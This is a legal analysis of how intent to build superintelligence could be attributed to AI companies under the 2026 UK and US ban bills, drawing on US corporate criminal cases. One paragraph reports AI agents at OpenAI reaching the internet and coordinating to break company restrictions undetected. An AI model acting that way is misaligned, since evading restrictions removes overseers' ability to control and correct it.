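# Attributing Intent to Build Superintelligence to a Corporation Rather Than to Individuals

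## What a ban based on intent must prove, and the problem of a corporate defendant

Artificial superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than humans across most tasks. In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills that would make developing it a crime. Under both bills, guilt depends at least partly on what the developer intended or what risks it took. Most of these developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A company has no mind of its own, so before a prosecutor can show that it meant to build superintelligence, the law must specify whose state of mind counts as the company's. Lawyers use the term "attribution" for treating a person's act or state of mind as the company's own.

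Courts and legislatures have developed several rules for attributing intent to a corporation, and they differ greatly. On the same emails and testimony, a jury might properly convict a company under American federal law and acquit it under the older English common law. The effect of an intent-based ban therefore depends on both the offence and the attribution rule used with it.

### The act and the state of mind

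In a serious criminal case, the prosecutor normally has to prove both a prohibited act and a mental element, which is the state of mind the offence requires. The same act can involve different states of mind. Suppose an arsonist burns down a house and someone asleep upstairs dies. Lawyers would describe the arsonist's attitude to the death as purpose if the aim was to kill that person, knowledge if the aim was to collect the insurance money but the arsonist knew the sleeper would almost certainly die, and recklessness if the aim was the money and the arsonist was aware that somebody might be inside.

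The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, defines purpose, knowledge and recklessness fairly exactly. A person acts with purpose when the result is their conscious object. They act with knowledge when they are practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not they want it. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. English judges use "intention" a little more broadly than "purpose", since a jury may find intention where the defendant foresaw a result as virtually certain.

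These distinctions matter more than usual in a ban on superintelligence because the prohibited act is so hard to tell apart from lawful business. A lab might train a large model as a step towards superintelligence. It might also train the same model to sell a coding assistant, while its researchers are practically certain that the result will cross the statutory line, or while they put the chance at one in twenty. An inspector in the data centre would see the same chips running the same computation in all three cases. The prosecutor also cannot point to a finished product, because the ban is meant to stop the work before anyone finishes. The case therefore has to rest on the developer's aim, or on some measurable proxy for it.

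Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) observe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many AI labs have a stated goal of building AI that can surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. Such a statement may not be enough to prove a corporation's intent, because a particular person made it and the goal may not match what the statute forbids.

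### Whose mind?

Suppose a chief executive tells investors that the company will build superintelligence within three years. The head of research regards this as sales talk and approves a very large training run to improve a coding product. An engineer starts the run with no opinion either way. The engineer performed the act, the head of research made the decision, and only the chief executive, who may not have known about this run, had the forbidden aim. Did the company intentionally try to develop superintelligence?

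A statute that forbids any "person" from acting with intent to build superintelligence, and defines companies as persons, establishes only that prosecutors can charge a company.

One type of approach is derivative liability, in which the court looks for a person who committed the offence, including its mental element, and a legal rule then attributes that person's guilt to the company. If no individual is guilty, the company can't be guilty either. In the example, the prosecutor would need to show that one of the three people both committed the act and had the aim, perhaps by arguing that the chief executive ordered or encouraged the run. American and English courts both mostly work this way, though they differ sharply on how senior the guilty person must be.

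Direct liability rests on the organisation's own fault. The law may give the company a duty, such as testing its models, and punish it for failing to do so, without inquiring into anybody's thoughts. A court may also go further and find an intention in the company's decisions, budgets and systems, whatever any one employee believed. This suits large organisations, where work and knowledge are so divided that perhaps no single person commits the whole offence. It also requires an account of what it means for an organisation to intend something, which derivative liability does not.

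### The draft UK bill

ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group, wrote the British proposal with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, and the bill's second reading was scheduled for 13 November (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). More than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister to support it. The government declined, though ministers remained open to narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

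ControlAI had a complete draft by May 2026 and, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), published the bill on 7 September, the day before Sobel presented it. Pinsent Masons quote a definition of superintelligence from Sobel's bill that matches the May definition except that "capability" replaces "capabilities". This is good evidence that the core of the May draft remained in the bill, but weaker evidence about the individual offence clauses, which ControlAI could have changed without altering the definition.

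Section 3 of the May text of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence system as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can disable or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The section does not mention intelligence or human performance, so a lab that announces a plan to exceed humans at every cognitive task has not explicitly announced a plan to build something that meets the definition. English courts presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind for each of its elements. A defendant could therefore argue that it wanted a confined system capable of brilliant scientific work and never a threat to the state. A prosecutor would reply that the first plainly entails the second, and the draft leaves a court to decide.

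Section 7(1)(a) then makes it an offence to "intentionally engage in activities designed to develop" such a system, or to facilitate its development. The word "intentionally" adds little, since companies rarely train frontier models by accident. The offence depends mostly on the words "designed to", and the draft does not specify whose design. On one reading, somebody must have had superintelligence as their purpose, and with a corporate defendant a court must then decide whose purpose counts. On another reading, the phrase describes the activities themselves, much as a lock pick is designed to open locks no matter who is holding it, and a court could find the design in project plans and training targets. The second reading would make companies considerably easier to convict, because it comes close to direct liability.

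Section 7(2) further reduces what a prosecutor must prove. Activities designed to facilitate superintelligence include automated AI research, where AI systems do a substantial part of the work of improving AI, and activities designed to produce a material improvement in a "precursor skill". The Home Secretary would have to list at least four of these skills by regulation: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. So a prosecutor who could not show that a company was aiming at superintelligence might still show that a team was trying to make a model better at unaided hacking. That is far easier to prove, since teams tend to write such targets down. It also makes attribution easier, because a team leader with no view on the company's long-term ambitions could have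 the necessary purpose.

Under section 7(3), it would be no defence to the intentional offence that the developer hoped to produce benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or did the work as an adjunct to research for other purposes.

Section 7(1)(b) covers people who act with "reckless disregard" of the risk of developing superintelligence, which section 8 defines. There must have been a substantial risk, and the defendant must have failed to give it due consideration, or gone ahead despite it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. Since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003, English judges have generally required that a reckless defendant was aware of the risk. Section 8 drops that requirement for a developer who never properly considered the risk, which makes this part of the test closer to negligence than to recklessness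 as most lawyers use the word.

Two presumptions make the offence easier to prove. The court presumes a substantial risk if the defendant's activities resulted in, or were materially connected with, a material improvement in a precursor skill. It presumes recklessness if a developer breached the government's prescribed precautions at the time of the alleged offence and the breach was materially connected with the risk, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The court must also consider any failure to act on warnings or test results.

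Recklessness of this sort only partly lets a prosecutor avoid the problem of the corporate mind. The comparison is with a reasonable person who has "the same knowledge", so the court still has to decide what the company knew. If a safety team had an alarming test result that never reached the board, for example, the court must decide whether the company knew about it. But a prosecutor can prove a failure to consider a risk without attributing a thought to anyone, by showing that nobody ran a test or held a meeting about it.

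The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* recounts that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. Nobody suggests that this amounted to developing superintelligence. If a future breach of the same kind did, a prosecutor who had to prove purpose or knowledge might be unable to show that anyone at the company had either before the breach was discovered. Under section 8, the prosecutor could argue instead that the company should have been watching.

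The draft allows for corporate defendants. Section 36 defines "person" to include a body corporate, a partnership and an unincorporated association, and another clause sets fines for offenders that are not individuals. Yet the draft has no rule for deciding what a body corporate intended. The closest provision is section 38(2), which treats a person as engaging in activities in the United Kingdom if that person directs, controls or materially influences them there. For that purpose, a court may consider funding decisions, the allocation of computing power and the setting of technical objectives. One might infer a company's aim from the same facts, but ControlAI uses them to settle where an activity took place and who was behind it. Another clause moves from a company's offence to the individuals responsible for it, rather than from individuals to the company.

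This omission is normal, since most British criminal statutes contain no rules on attribution and the general law applies instead. That law now combines the common-law search for a company's "directing mind and will" with a 2026 statutory rule on crimes by senior managers. The omission matters more here than in most statutes because so much of the main offence consists of an aim. If Parliament passed ControlAI's text unaltered, which companies it covered would depend on other law. The exception is section 13(9), which makes it an offence for a developer to fail, without reasonable excuse, to take the prescribed precautions. This is the simplest form of direct liability, and a prosecutor could prove the offence without establishing anybody's intention.

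### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that included systems that "match" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The change would matter at a trial about intent, because a company that openly aims at human-level AI and no further would have been aiming at a banned system under the earlier wording, but arguably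 is not under the first definition in the later one.

Either way, the bill covers systems well short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the bill, explains that no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill lists six of these, beginning with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. It would also impose a pause on advanced AI, covering systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new federal department has staff and rules in place.

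The sponsors' early summary specifies no mental element, providing only that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. But Reason reports that the criminal penalties in the text as introduced cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A prosecutor would therefore not need to prove that anyone was trying to build superintelligence. It would presumably be enough to prove that the defendant took an unjustified risk that a system would have one of the listed traits.

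That standard may be easy to meet. Reason points out that the sponsors, in announcing the bill, described today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI and to get past restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities correspond to listed traits, so the magazine concludes that the bill would outlaw what frontier labs already make. That conclusion is open to dispute, because a court might read "automate" in the statute more narrowly than the sponsors used it in a press release. Even so, a developer could hardly claim ignorance of a risk that the bill's sponsors had announced to the press.

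Prosecutors may still have to prove a lab's purpose if they charge it with trying and failing to violate the ban. The sponsors' early summary describes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban. If "attempts" has its usual meaning in American federal law, that charge would normally require proof that the lab intended to commit the completed crime.

By default, American law makes it much easier than British law does for prosecutors to attribute a crime to a corporation. Unless Congress provides otherwise, a federal court can hold a company responsible for a crime that an ordinary employee commits on the job and partly for the company's benefit. Under a recklessness standard, one careless research manager might therefore be enough to convict the firm. A British court applying similar wording would first consider how senior the manager was.

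Courts are unlikely to consider any of this soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar proposed that the next Congress prioritize a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI.

### Presuming the aim

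A ban can target a developer's aim without requiring the prosecutor to prove it. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement that sets limits on AI training and research. Article II presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond those limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence.

The draft's main limits are numerical. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need neither. Outside monitored facilities, nobody may gather more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which was about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025. An inspector can check these limits without reading the chief executive's emails or deciding whether a speech to investors was sincere. The disagreement between the chief executive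 and the head of research in the earlier example no longer matters. Attribution only requires establishing whose run it was, and it is much easier to find out who owns the chips and pays the electricity bill than who holds a corporate intention.

The drawback is that the presumption will often be false. By Scher and colleagues' figures, DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B roughly 5 × 10^24, and neither is a superintelligence. A company that repeated either run without permission, perhaps to make a cheap chatbot in a language the big labs neglect, would be presumed to be pursuing one. Scher and colleagues defend a low limit on the ground that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and that a limit set too high could be catastrophic. This is a decent argument for the limit but a much weaker one for the presumption, since uncertainty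 about what a training run will produce is little evidence of what the developer hoped to build.

The presumption can also miss a developer who is seeking superintelligence, because improving algorithms may let the developer get further each year while staying under 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues recognize this and add restrictions on research that advances towards superintelligence. But research can't be measured the way computing power can, so somebody must judge what a given project advances towards, which brings back part of the inquiry that the presumption had removed.

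Governments face a further difficulty when they turn the agreement into criminal law. States can agree to presume whatever they like about one another's programmes, but criminal courts are stricter about presumptions. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court rejected a jury instruction that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts, because the jury could have taken it to relieve the prosecution of proving intent. British courts allow some presumptions against a defendant, but test them against the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. A legislature could avoid most of this difficulty by making an unauthorised training run an offence in itself, with no reference to superintelligence. The offence would then be a breach of a licensing rule, which is also a more accurate description of the wrong if the company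 only wanted a better chatbot, but the prosecution would no longer be claiming that the defendant was trying to build superintelligence.

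## Respondeat superior: the employee's intent becomes the company's

Under US federal law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee or other agent commits it within the scope of the job and intends, at least in part, to benefit the company. This applies even if the board knew nothing about the crime. The rule is a form of derivative liability called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer".

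### From tort to crime

The rule comes from the law of torts, the civil wrongs for which a victim can claim damages. If a brewery's driver carelessly runs somebody down while delivering beer, the brewery has to pay. The U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to criminal law in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). For most of the period in question, the railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers agreed by letter to give a Detroit dealer a rate of 18 cents, partly to keep the dealer from shipping the sugar by water. The railroad collected the full rate and later refunded the difference, a kind of rebate that the Elkins Act of 1903 had made a crime. A jury convicted both the assistant traffic manager, who was fined $6,000, and the railroad, which was fined $108,000.

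The railroad's lawyers argued that the fine would punish innocent stockholders, and that nobody could have authorised the rebates on the company's behalf because a board has no legal power to authorise a crime. By that reasoning, a company could hardly ever commit one. Justice William Day, writing for the court, reasoned from tort law. A company already owed damages for wrongs its agents committed on the job, even recklessly or against express orders, because the agents were acting for its benefit. Day wrote that punishing the company went "only a step farther". For offences that consist of purposely doing what a statute prohibits, the court saw no good reason why companies should not be "charged with the knowledge and purposes of their agents".

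Extending this rule from civil to criminal cases was a bigger step than Day suggested. Damages compensate a victim, and it seems fair that a business should bear the costs of its operations even if nobody senior was to blame, but a criminal conviction expresses blame. Day defended the extension on policy grounds, arguing that the laws against rebates had not worked while only individuals faced punishment, and that companies carried on nearly all interstate commerce. This is a good argument for some kind of corporate criminal liability, but a weaker one for attributing the most junior employee's purpose to the company. The railroad's two managers were not junior, since the company had authorised them to set freight rates.

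Congress had also written the rule into the Elkins Act, so the court was mostly applying the statute, as Thomas points out in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad*. Lower courts then applied the rule under statutes that never mentioned it, and by 1943 the Supreme Court considered an explicit provision unnecessary. Courts would therefore almost certainly apply respondeat superior to a federal ban on superintelligence that covered companies but didn't address attribution.

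### An employee commits the offence

In *Standard Oil Company of Texas v. United States* (1962), the Fifth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, said that even "menial" employees can make a company criminally liable.

In *USA v. Ionia Management* (2009), the engine-room crew of an oil tanker, the *Kriton*, routinely discharged oily waste water into the sea through a "magic hose" that bypassed the ship's cleaning equipment. They made false entries in the oil record book, hid the hose from Coast Guard inspectors and lied to them. A jury convicted Ionia, the company that managed the ship, on all eighteen counts, and the judge fined it $4.9 million. Ionia argued on appeal to the Second Circuit that a company should be liable only for the acts of managerial employees. The court replied that this seemed to conflict with its precedents.

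The decision rejects a managerial limit less firmly than it appears to. Ionia had not raised the point at trial, so the judges checked only for plain error, and they had overwhelming evidence that the ship's chief engineers had told the crew to use the hose. A company could still argue for the limit if the offender was a junior employee and its lawyers objected in time, but it would have to overcome the older precedents.

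*Ionia* matters for intent-based bans because the jury also convicted the company on three counts of falsifying records in a federal investigation, an offence that requires an intent to impede or influence the investigation. The company was guilty because a ship's crew had that intent.

### Within the scope of the job

An employee acts within the scope of the job when doing the general kind of work they were hired to do, even in a way the company has forbidden. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), hotels in Portland, Oregon, had joined an association to attract conventions. The association asked the hotels' suppliers for contributions equal to one per cent of their sales to member hotels, and the hotels agreed to buy less from any supplier that did not pay. This was an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute.

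Western International Hotels, another of the defendants, appealed. Its president testified that the boycott was contrary to company policy. The manager of its Portland hotel and his assistant had twice told the purchasing agent not to take part. The agent threatened a supplier anyway, and said he did it out of anger at the supplier's representative. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction. The agent had complete authority over which suppliers the hotel used, so threatening to take its business elsewhere was within his job, and the company could not clear itself with general instructions that it made too little effort to enforce. The judges thought the hotel manager's acquittal was irrelevant. A company can be convicted only if someone committed the offence, but the prosecutor does not have to convict that person.

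*Hilton* is less useful to a prosecutor who has to prove purpose. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting the Sherman Act, under which most offences require no specific intent, and it acknowledged that courts more readily attribute agents' crimes to companies under such statutes. The hotels argued that they only wanted to bring convention business to Portland. The court answered that the boycott was the necessary and direct consequence of the scheme, and that the Act required no further intent. A lab that said it only wanted a better coding assistant would have a much stronger argument than the hotels did if the ban required the purpose of building superintelligence.

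### Partly to benefit the company

In *Standard Oil of Texas*, three oilfield employees were secretly accepting money and merchandise from an independent producer. They issued receipts for oil the producer's wells never yielded, then hid the shortage by drawing some 6,000 extra barrels a month from wells Standard operated. Standard was in effect paying the producer for oil that already belonged to Standard and its co-owners. The trial judge nevertheless convicted Standard and its pipeline subsidiary of knowingly handling illegally produced oil, reasoning that dealing with oil and receipts was the employees' normal function.

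The Fifth Circuit reversed the convictions. The judges observed that handling cash is a bank teller's normal function too, but a teller who pockets it does not make the bank a criminal. A company is guilty only if the employee intended to benefit it. Whether the company gained anything is only evidence of that intent, so it can be guilty even if the employee's scheme ends up harming it.

A company can be liable for an employee's crime even if he acted partly for himself, as long as he also intended to benefit the company. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the part of its Justice Manual that guides prosecutors in charging companies, cites a 1985 case about a medical laboratory business. The company argued that the employee had broken the law out of personal ambition. The court replied that his advancement depended on the company's doing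 well and staying out of trouble with its regulator, so he had acted partly for its benefit. By that reasoning, almost any employee who wants a promotion is acting partly for the company.

Thomas goes further and reports that courts now ask only whether the company could have benefited, which leaves little of the requirement. One of his examples is a company convicted of fraud even though its own employee had embezzled the money. The Department of Justice still describes the test as one of actual intent, so the requirement should still protect a company whose employee is secretly working for somebody else, though it may not protect companies from much more than that.

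### One researcher's purpose

Suppose Congress made it a crime to train an AI system for the purpose of creating superintelligence, but didn't specify whose purpose counts as a company's. A researcher at a large lab has authority to start training runs. The researcher's manager approves a run as a routine improvement to a coding product, but the researcher designs and starts it in the hope that it will produce superintelligence, and says so in a message to a friend. The researcher has acted with the forbidden purpose while doing their job, and presumably knows that a much more capable model would be valuable to the lab. A jury could therefore convict the lab of purposely trying to build superintelligence, even if every director and executive would have opposed it.

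The lab's best argument would probably be that the researcher did not act to benefit it. The researcher might testify that they wanted superintelligence for humanity's sake and gave no thought to the lab. If the jury believed this completely, *Standard Oil of Texas* would support an acquittal. But the prosecutor could point to the researcher's shares in the company or hopes of promotion, and the rule requires only that benefiting the lab was one of the researcher's motives. The lab would have a much stronger defence if the researcher had been selling the results to a competitor.

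The purpose also has to accompany the prohibited act. A lab that recruits people with talk of superintelligence will employ many who hope to build it, but the hopes of an employee who only maintains the billing system would not make the company guilty. The prosecutor would need someone who had the purpose and who also took part in the training, ordered it, or knowingly helped with it.

A legislature that disliked this result could change it with a sentence or two limiting which employees' intent is attributed to the company. Many American states already have such a limit in their general criminal law.

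### State rules that look for a manager

The best-known limit is section 2.07 of the Model Penal Code. For many crimes, it makes a company guilty only if the board of directors or a "high managerial agent", acting for the company within the scope of their office, authorised, requested, commanded, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence. Thomas reports that most states have adopted this approach, although federal courts have not. In the example above, the researcher's purpose would not be enough by itself. The prosecutor would have to show that somebody senior ordered, approved or took part in the offence, or at least consciously disregarded the risk of it.

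How senior the employee must be depends on the state. The Code describes a high managerial agent as someone whose conduct may fairly be taken to represent the company's policy. The N.Y. Penal Law's section on *Criminal liability of corporations* includes officers and anyone with comparable authority over company policy or the supervision of subordinates as a manager. A lab's head of research would surely qualify under both definitions. The leader of a ten-person training team might qualify in New York, in which case the limit would exclude fewer people than the term "high managerial agent" suggests.

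A ban on superintelligence might well fall under an exception. The Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes, as they stood in 2010, followed the Code in making a company liable for the act of any agent on the job when a statute outside the criminal code defines the offence and is plainly meant to impose liability on companies. A state ban written as a separate AI statute and obviously directed at the large labs could meet both conditions. The Code limits this liability with a defence that federal law lacks. For most offences in this category, the company can avoid conviction by proving that the manager responsible for supervising the work used due diligence to prevent the crime.

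Minnesota's courts developed their own limit. In *State v. Christy Pontiac-GMC, Inc.* (1984), a salesman and fleet manager at a car dealership had forged customers' signatures on applications for two expired General Motors rebates, of $700 and $500. The dealership argued that it could not commit theft or forgery because an artificial person cannot have the specific intent to defraud. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected this argument. Companies already paid damages for fraud, which also involves a state of mind, and the court saw no reason to treat crimes differently.

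But the court did not think the salesman's intent was sufficient. The crime also had to reflect corporate policy, so in addition to the two federal requirements of scope and benefit, the prosecutor had to prove that management had authorised, tolerated or ratified it. The court found enough evidence of this. An officer had signed one of the backdated order forms, and when a customer complained, the president offered him half the rebate to "call it even". The dealership contacted General Motors only after the state attorney general's office began asking questions. Yet investigators had looked at 50 rebates and found only these two irregular, so "policy" is a rather strong word for what happened. Managers can apparently satisfy the policy requirement by how they behave after they find out about the crime. A lab in Minnesota that discovered what its researcher had been trying to do, and then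 kept the model and gave the researcher a bonus, would risk criminal liability.

### What a compliance programme is worth

In a federal trial, a lab's precautions would not be a defence if an employee committed the offence anyway. This would be true even if the lab required senior approval for every large training run, recorded the reason for each run, and dismissed anyone who misstated that reason.

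In *Ionia*, a coalition of business groups and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) asked the Second Circuit to change this by requiring the prosecution to prove, as a separate element, that the company lacked effective policies for deterring and detecting crime. The court refused, citing its own precedent. It accepted only that a compliance programme may be relevant to whether the employee was acting within the scope of the job.

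Compliance has more influence before the trial. The Department of Justice lists eleven factors for prosecutors to weigh when deciding how to treat a company. One is the adequacy and effectiveness of its compliance programme, both when the offence occurred and when prosecutors make the charging decision. Others include how widespread the wrongdoing was, whether managers condoned it and whether the company reported it voluntarily. A company that does well on these may avoid charges altogether or obtain a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government drops the case if the company keeps its promises for a set period. But companies cannot enforce the guidance in court, and the guidance says that a prosecution may be viable even if the company had a policy against the conduct.

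The federal Sentencing Guidelines generally allow a lower fine for a company that had an effective compliance programme at the time of the offence. But the guidelines for calculating fines do not cover every crime. They did not cover Ionia's, so the judge set the fine under the general sentencing statutes. They might not cover a new offence of developing superintelligence either, until the Sentencing Commission wrote a guideline for it.

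### Is the rule too broad?

Andrew Weissmann, a former director of the Justice Department's Enron Task Force, represented the coalition in *Ionia*. He and Newman had made the same proposal two years earlier in *Rethinking Criminal Corporate Liability*. They argue that convicting a company with good controls serves neither of the main aims of punishment. A conviction would not deter wrongdoing, because the company is already doing what the government would order it to do afterward, and the company has done nothing that deserves punishment, unless merely employing a criminal is wrong. They add that few companies will risk an indictment, let alone a trial, so prosecutors can use a very broad rule to extract settlements from blameless companies.

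The Ninth Circuit defended the rule in *Hilton* on several grounds. In a large, decentralised company, the person responsible for an offence is hard to identify. Owners press managers for profit and managers press their staff, so employees may not take a general instruction to obey the law seriously. The company also keeps the proceeds. Making it liable gives its owners and managers a strong reason to police their employees, and the judges took companies' efforts to avoid conviction as a sign that the threat works. Much of this applies to an AI lab racing its competitors, which might forbid work on superintelligence in its handbook but promote whoever achieves the largest jump in capability.

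The Ninth Circuit also supposed that senior managers had usually taken part in the policy behind an antitrust offence, or at least come to know of it. Where prosecutors can prove this, they could often convict the company under the Model Penal Code's narrower rule too. The federal rule matters mainly when the managers did not know, or when prosecutors cannot prove that they did. So the best argument for the federal rule is that requiring proof of managers' involvement rewards them for staying ignorant.

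Weissmann and Newman's proposal partly answers that argument, since a company whose managers deliberately avoid finding things out does not have effective controls. They also cite the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's argument that strict liability may discourage a company from monitoring its staff, presumably because whatever it discovers can help convict it. Their proposal would be harder to apply to superintelligence than to fraud. They expect juries to judge a company's controls by standards that prosecutors and regulators have worked out over many cases, and no comparable body of cases exists on how a lab should prevent its researchers from pursuing superintelligence.

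One of their examples of unfair pressure is the settlement that Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase reached with state prosecutors over their dealings with Enron. The Manhattan district attorney reportedly said that it would have been hard to show that any individual banker had intended to commit fraud. The banks may therefore have been innocent, but the case is an odd illustration of a rule that is too broad, because the prosecutors could not find even one banker with the necessary intent.

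### Is it also too narrow?

Thomas agrees that the rule is too broad but thinks its narrowness is the more serious defect. Respondeat superior requires one person who is guilty of the whole offence. If one employee performs the act and another has the state of mind, or if nobody can separate their contributions, the company is not guilty. But large organisations exist to combine many people's work into something none of them could produce alone. Thomas cites research in psychology and philosophy suggesting that people blame an organisation most readily when the wrongdoing is spread through it. He therefore thinks the rule works worst when blaming the organisation makes most sense. He expects the problem to grow as companies hand decisions to machine-learning systems.

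The earlier example is a case of this kind, since only the chief executive wanted superintelligence and other people approved and started the run. Some courts have been willing to combine what different employees know, but knowing about something is different from having it as a purpose.

Thomas considers excessive breadth the more tolerable of the two problems. Prosecutors can decline to charge a company that was barely at fault, and legislatures can require a more culpable state of mind. Neither measure helps when the rule fails to cover a company that deserves punishment. He also suggests that prosecutions fall disproportionately on very small firms partly because prosecutors must find a single offender. This is plausible, though large companies can also afford better lawyers and are well placed to negotiate agreements that avoid a conviction.

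In a prosecution over superintelligence today, breadth might well be the more common problem, because at a lab that openly pursues very advanced AI, there is a fair chance that someone working on the training runs shares that aim. But a large lab could adapt to a ban by keeping its most ambitious executives away from decisions about particular runs and requiring a commercial reason for each run. The people with the forbidden purpose would then not be the ones performing the act. A start-up whose founder personally trains the models could not do this.

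## Collective knowledge: adding together what employees know

Respondeat superior normally requires one employee who is guilty of the whole offence. Some American courts have relaxed this requirement where the missing element is knowledge. Under the collective-knowledge doctrine, they treat a company as knowing everything its employees have learned through their work, even if no single employee knew all of it. Collective intent, which would combine the partial states of mind of several people into a company's intention, is much more doubtful. If a ban on superintelligence requires purpose, prosecutors who cannot find one person with that purpose would need collective intent, not just collective knowledge.

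### Thirty-one cash withdrawals

The leading opinion is Judge Bownes's in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), written for the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within fifteen days. A bank committed a felony if it willfully failed to report as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

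James McDonough was a regular customer at one of the bank's branches. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller between two and four cheques at once. Each was for less than $10,000, but together they always came to more, and the teller gave him the cash in a lump sum. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. Prosecutors charged McDonough, the bank and two former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. McDonough and both head tellers were acquitted, but the jury convicted the bank on all 31 remaining counts.

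The bank appealed, partly over the trial judge's instructions to the jury about the bank's state of mind. She had told the jury that the bank knew whatever any one employee knew through the job, and also the sum of what all its employees knew. If employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another part and C a third, she said, then "the bank knows them all".

A conviction required a willful failure to report as well as knowledge. The judge gave the jury two ways to find willfulness, and neither involved adding employees' states of mind together. The bank had acted willfully if an employee, acting within the scope of the job, willfully failed to do what was necessary to file a report. Alternatively, the jury could find that the bank as an organisation had consciously avoided learning about and observing the requirement, so that its failure to file came from "some flagrant organizational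 indifference". To decide this, she said, jurors should look at how the bank informed its staff of the law, whether it checked that they complied, and how it carried out its stated policies.

The bank argued that the knowledge instruction let the jury convict it for negligently running a poor communications network. Bownes disagreed, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into pieces as they divide work, and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of those pieces. He considered the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because the bank was compartmentalised like any other large corporation.

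### The sick driver

For support, Bownes quoted Judge Dalton's opinion in *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc.* (1974). That case involved only a $100 penalty, but it is a clearer example of adding knowledge together, because the verdict seems to have depended on combining what different employees knew.

T.I.M.E.-D.C. was a trucking company with an absenteeism problem at its terminal in Winchester, Virginia. In 1972 it began sending drivers who called in sick a letter recording an unexcused absence. The company maintained that a doctor's note would cancel the letter, but it never published the policy, and the drivers disputed that anyone had told them about the note. Federal regulations prohibited the company from letting a driver work when illness made it unsafe. Once in September and once in October, a driver's wife called the dispatcher to say that her husband was sick. Each driver then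 called back and asked to work after all. The second, Carlton Brown, had an ear infection. He drove 110 miles, vomited, and ended up in an emergency room.

Dalton found the company not guilty over the first driver but guilty over Brown, because the drivers' union had filed a grievance about the letters before Brown's trip. The dispatcher knew that Brown had reported an illness and then changed his mind. From the grievance, the company also knew that the letters were worrying drivers in general. Someone who put these facts together would have realised that Brown's change of mind was poor evidence that he had recovered. Dalton did not require proof that any one person had done so. He wrote that a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that the information was never held by a single employee who "would have comprehended its full import".

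Dalton did not find that anybody wanted sick drivers on the road either. Because this was a regulatory offence, plain indifference to the rule was enough to make the violation willful, and the company's "hands-off" attitude qualified. He also read earlier trucking cases as holding that a company knows of a violation if it had the means to detect it. This standard is much looser than adding up what employees actually knew, and it comes close to convicting a company for what it should have known.

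### Narrower than its reputation

In *Bank of New England*, the bank was convicted and both head tellers were acquitted, but there was evidence that one of them, Murphy, was guilty. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that Murphy knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately did not file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". If the jury believed Wong, it could have convicted the bank over that withdrawal by ordinary respondeat superior. Murphy's acquittal would not have prevented this, just as the manager's acquittal did not help the company in *Hilton*.

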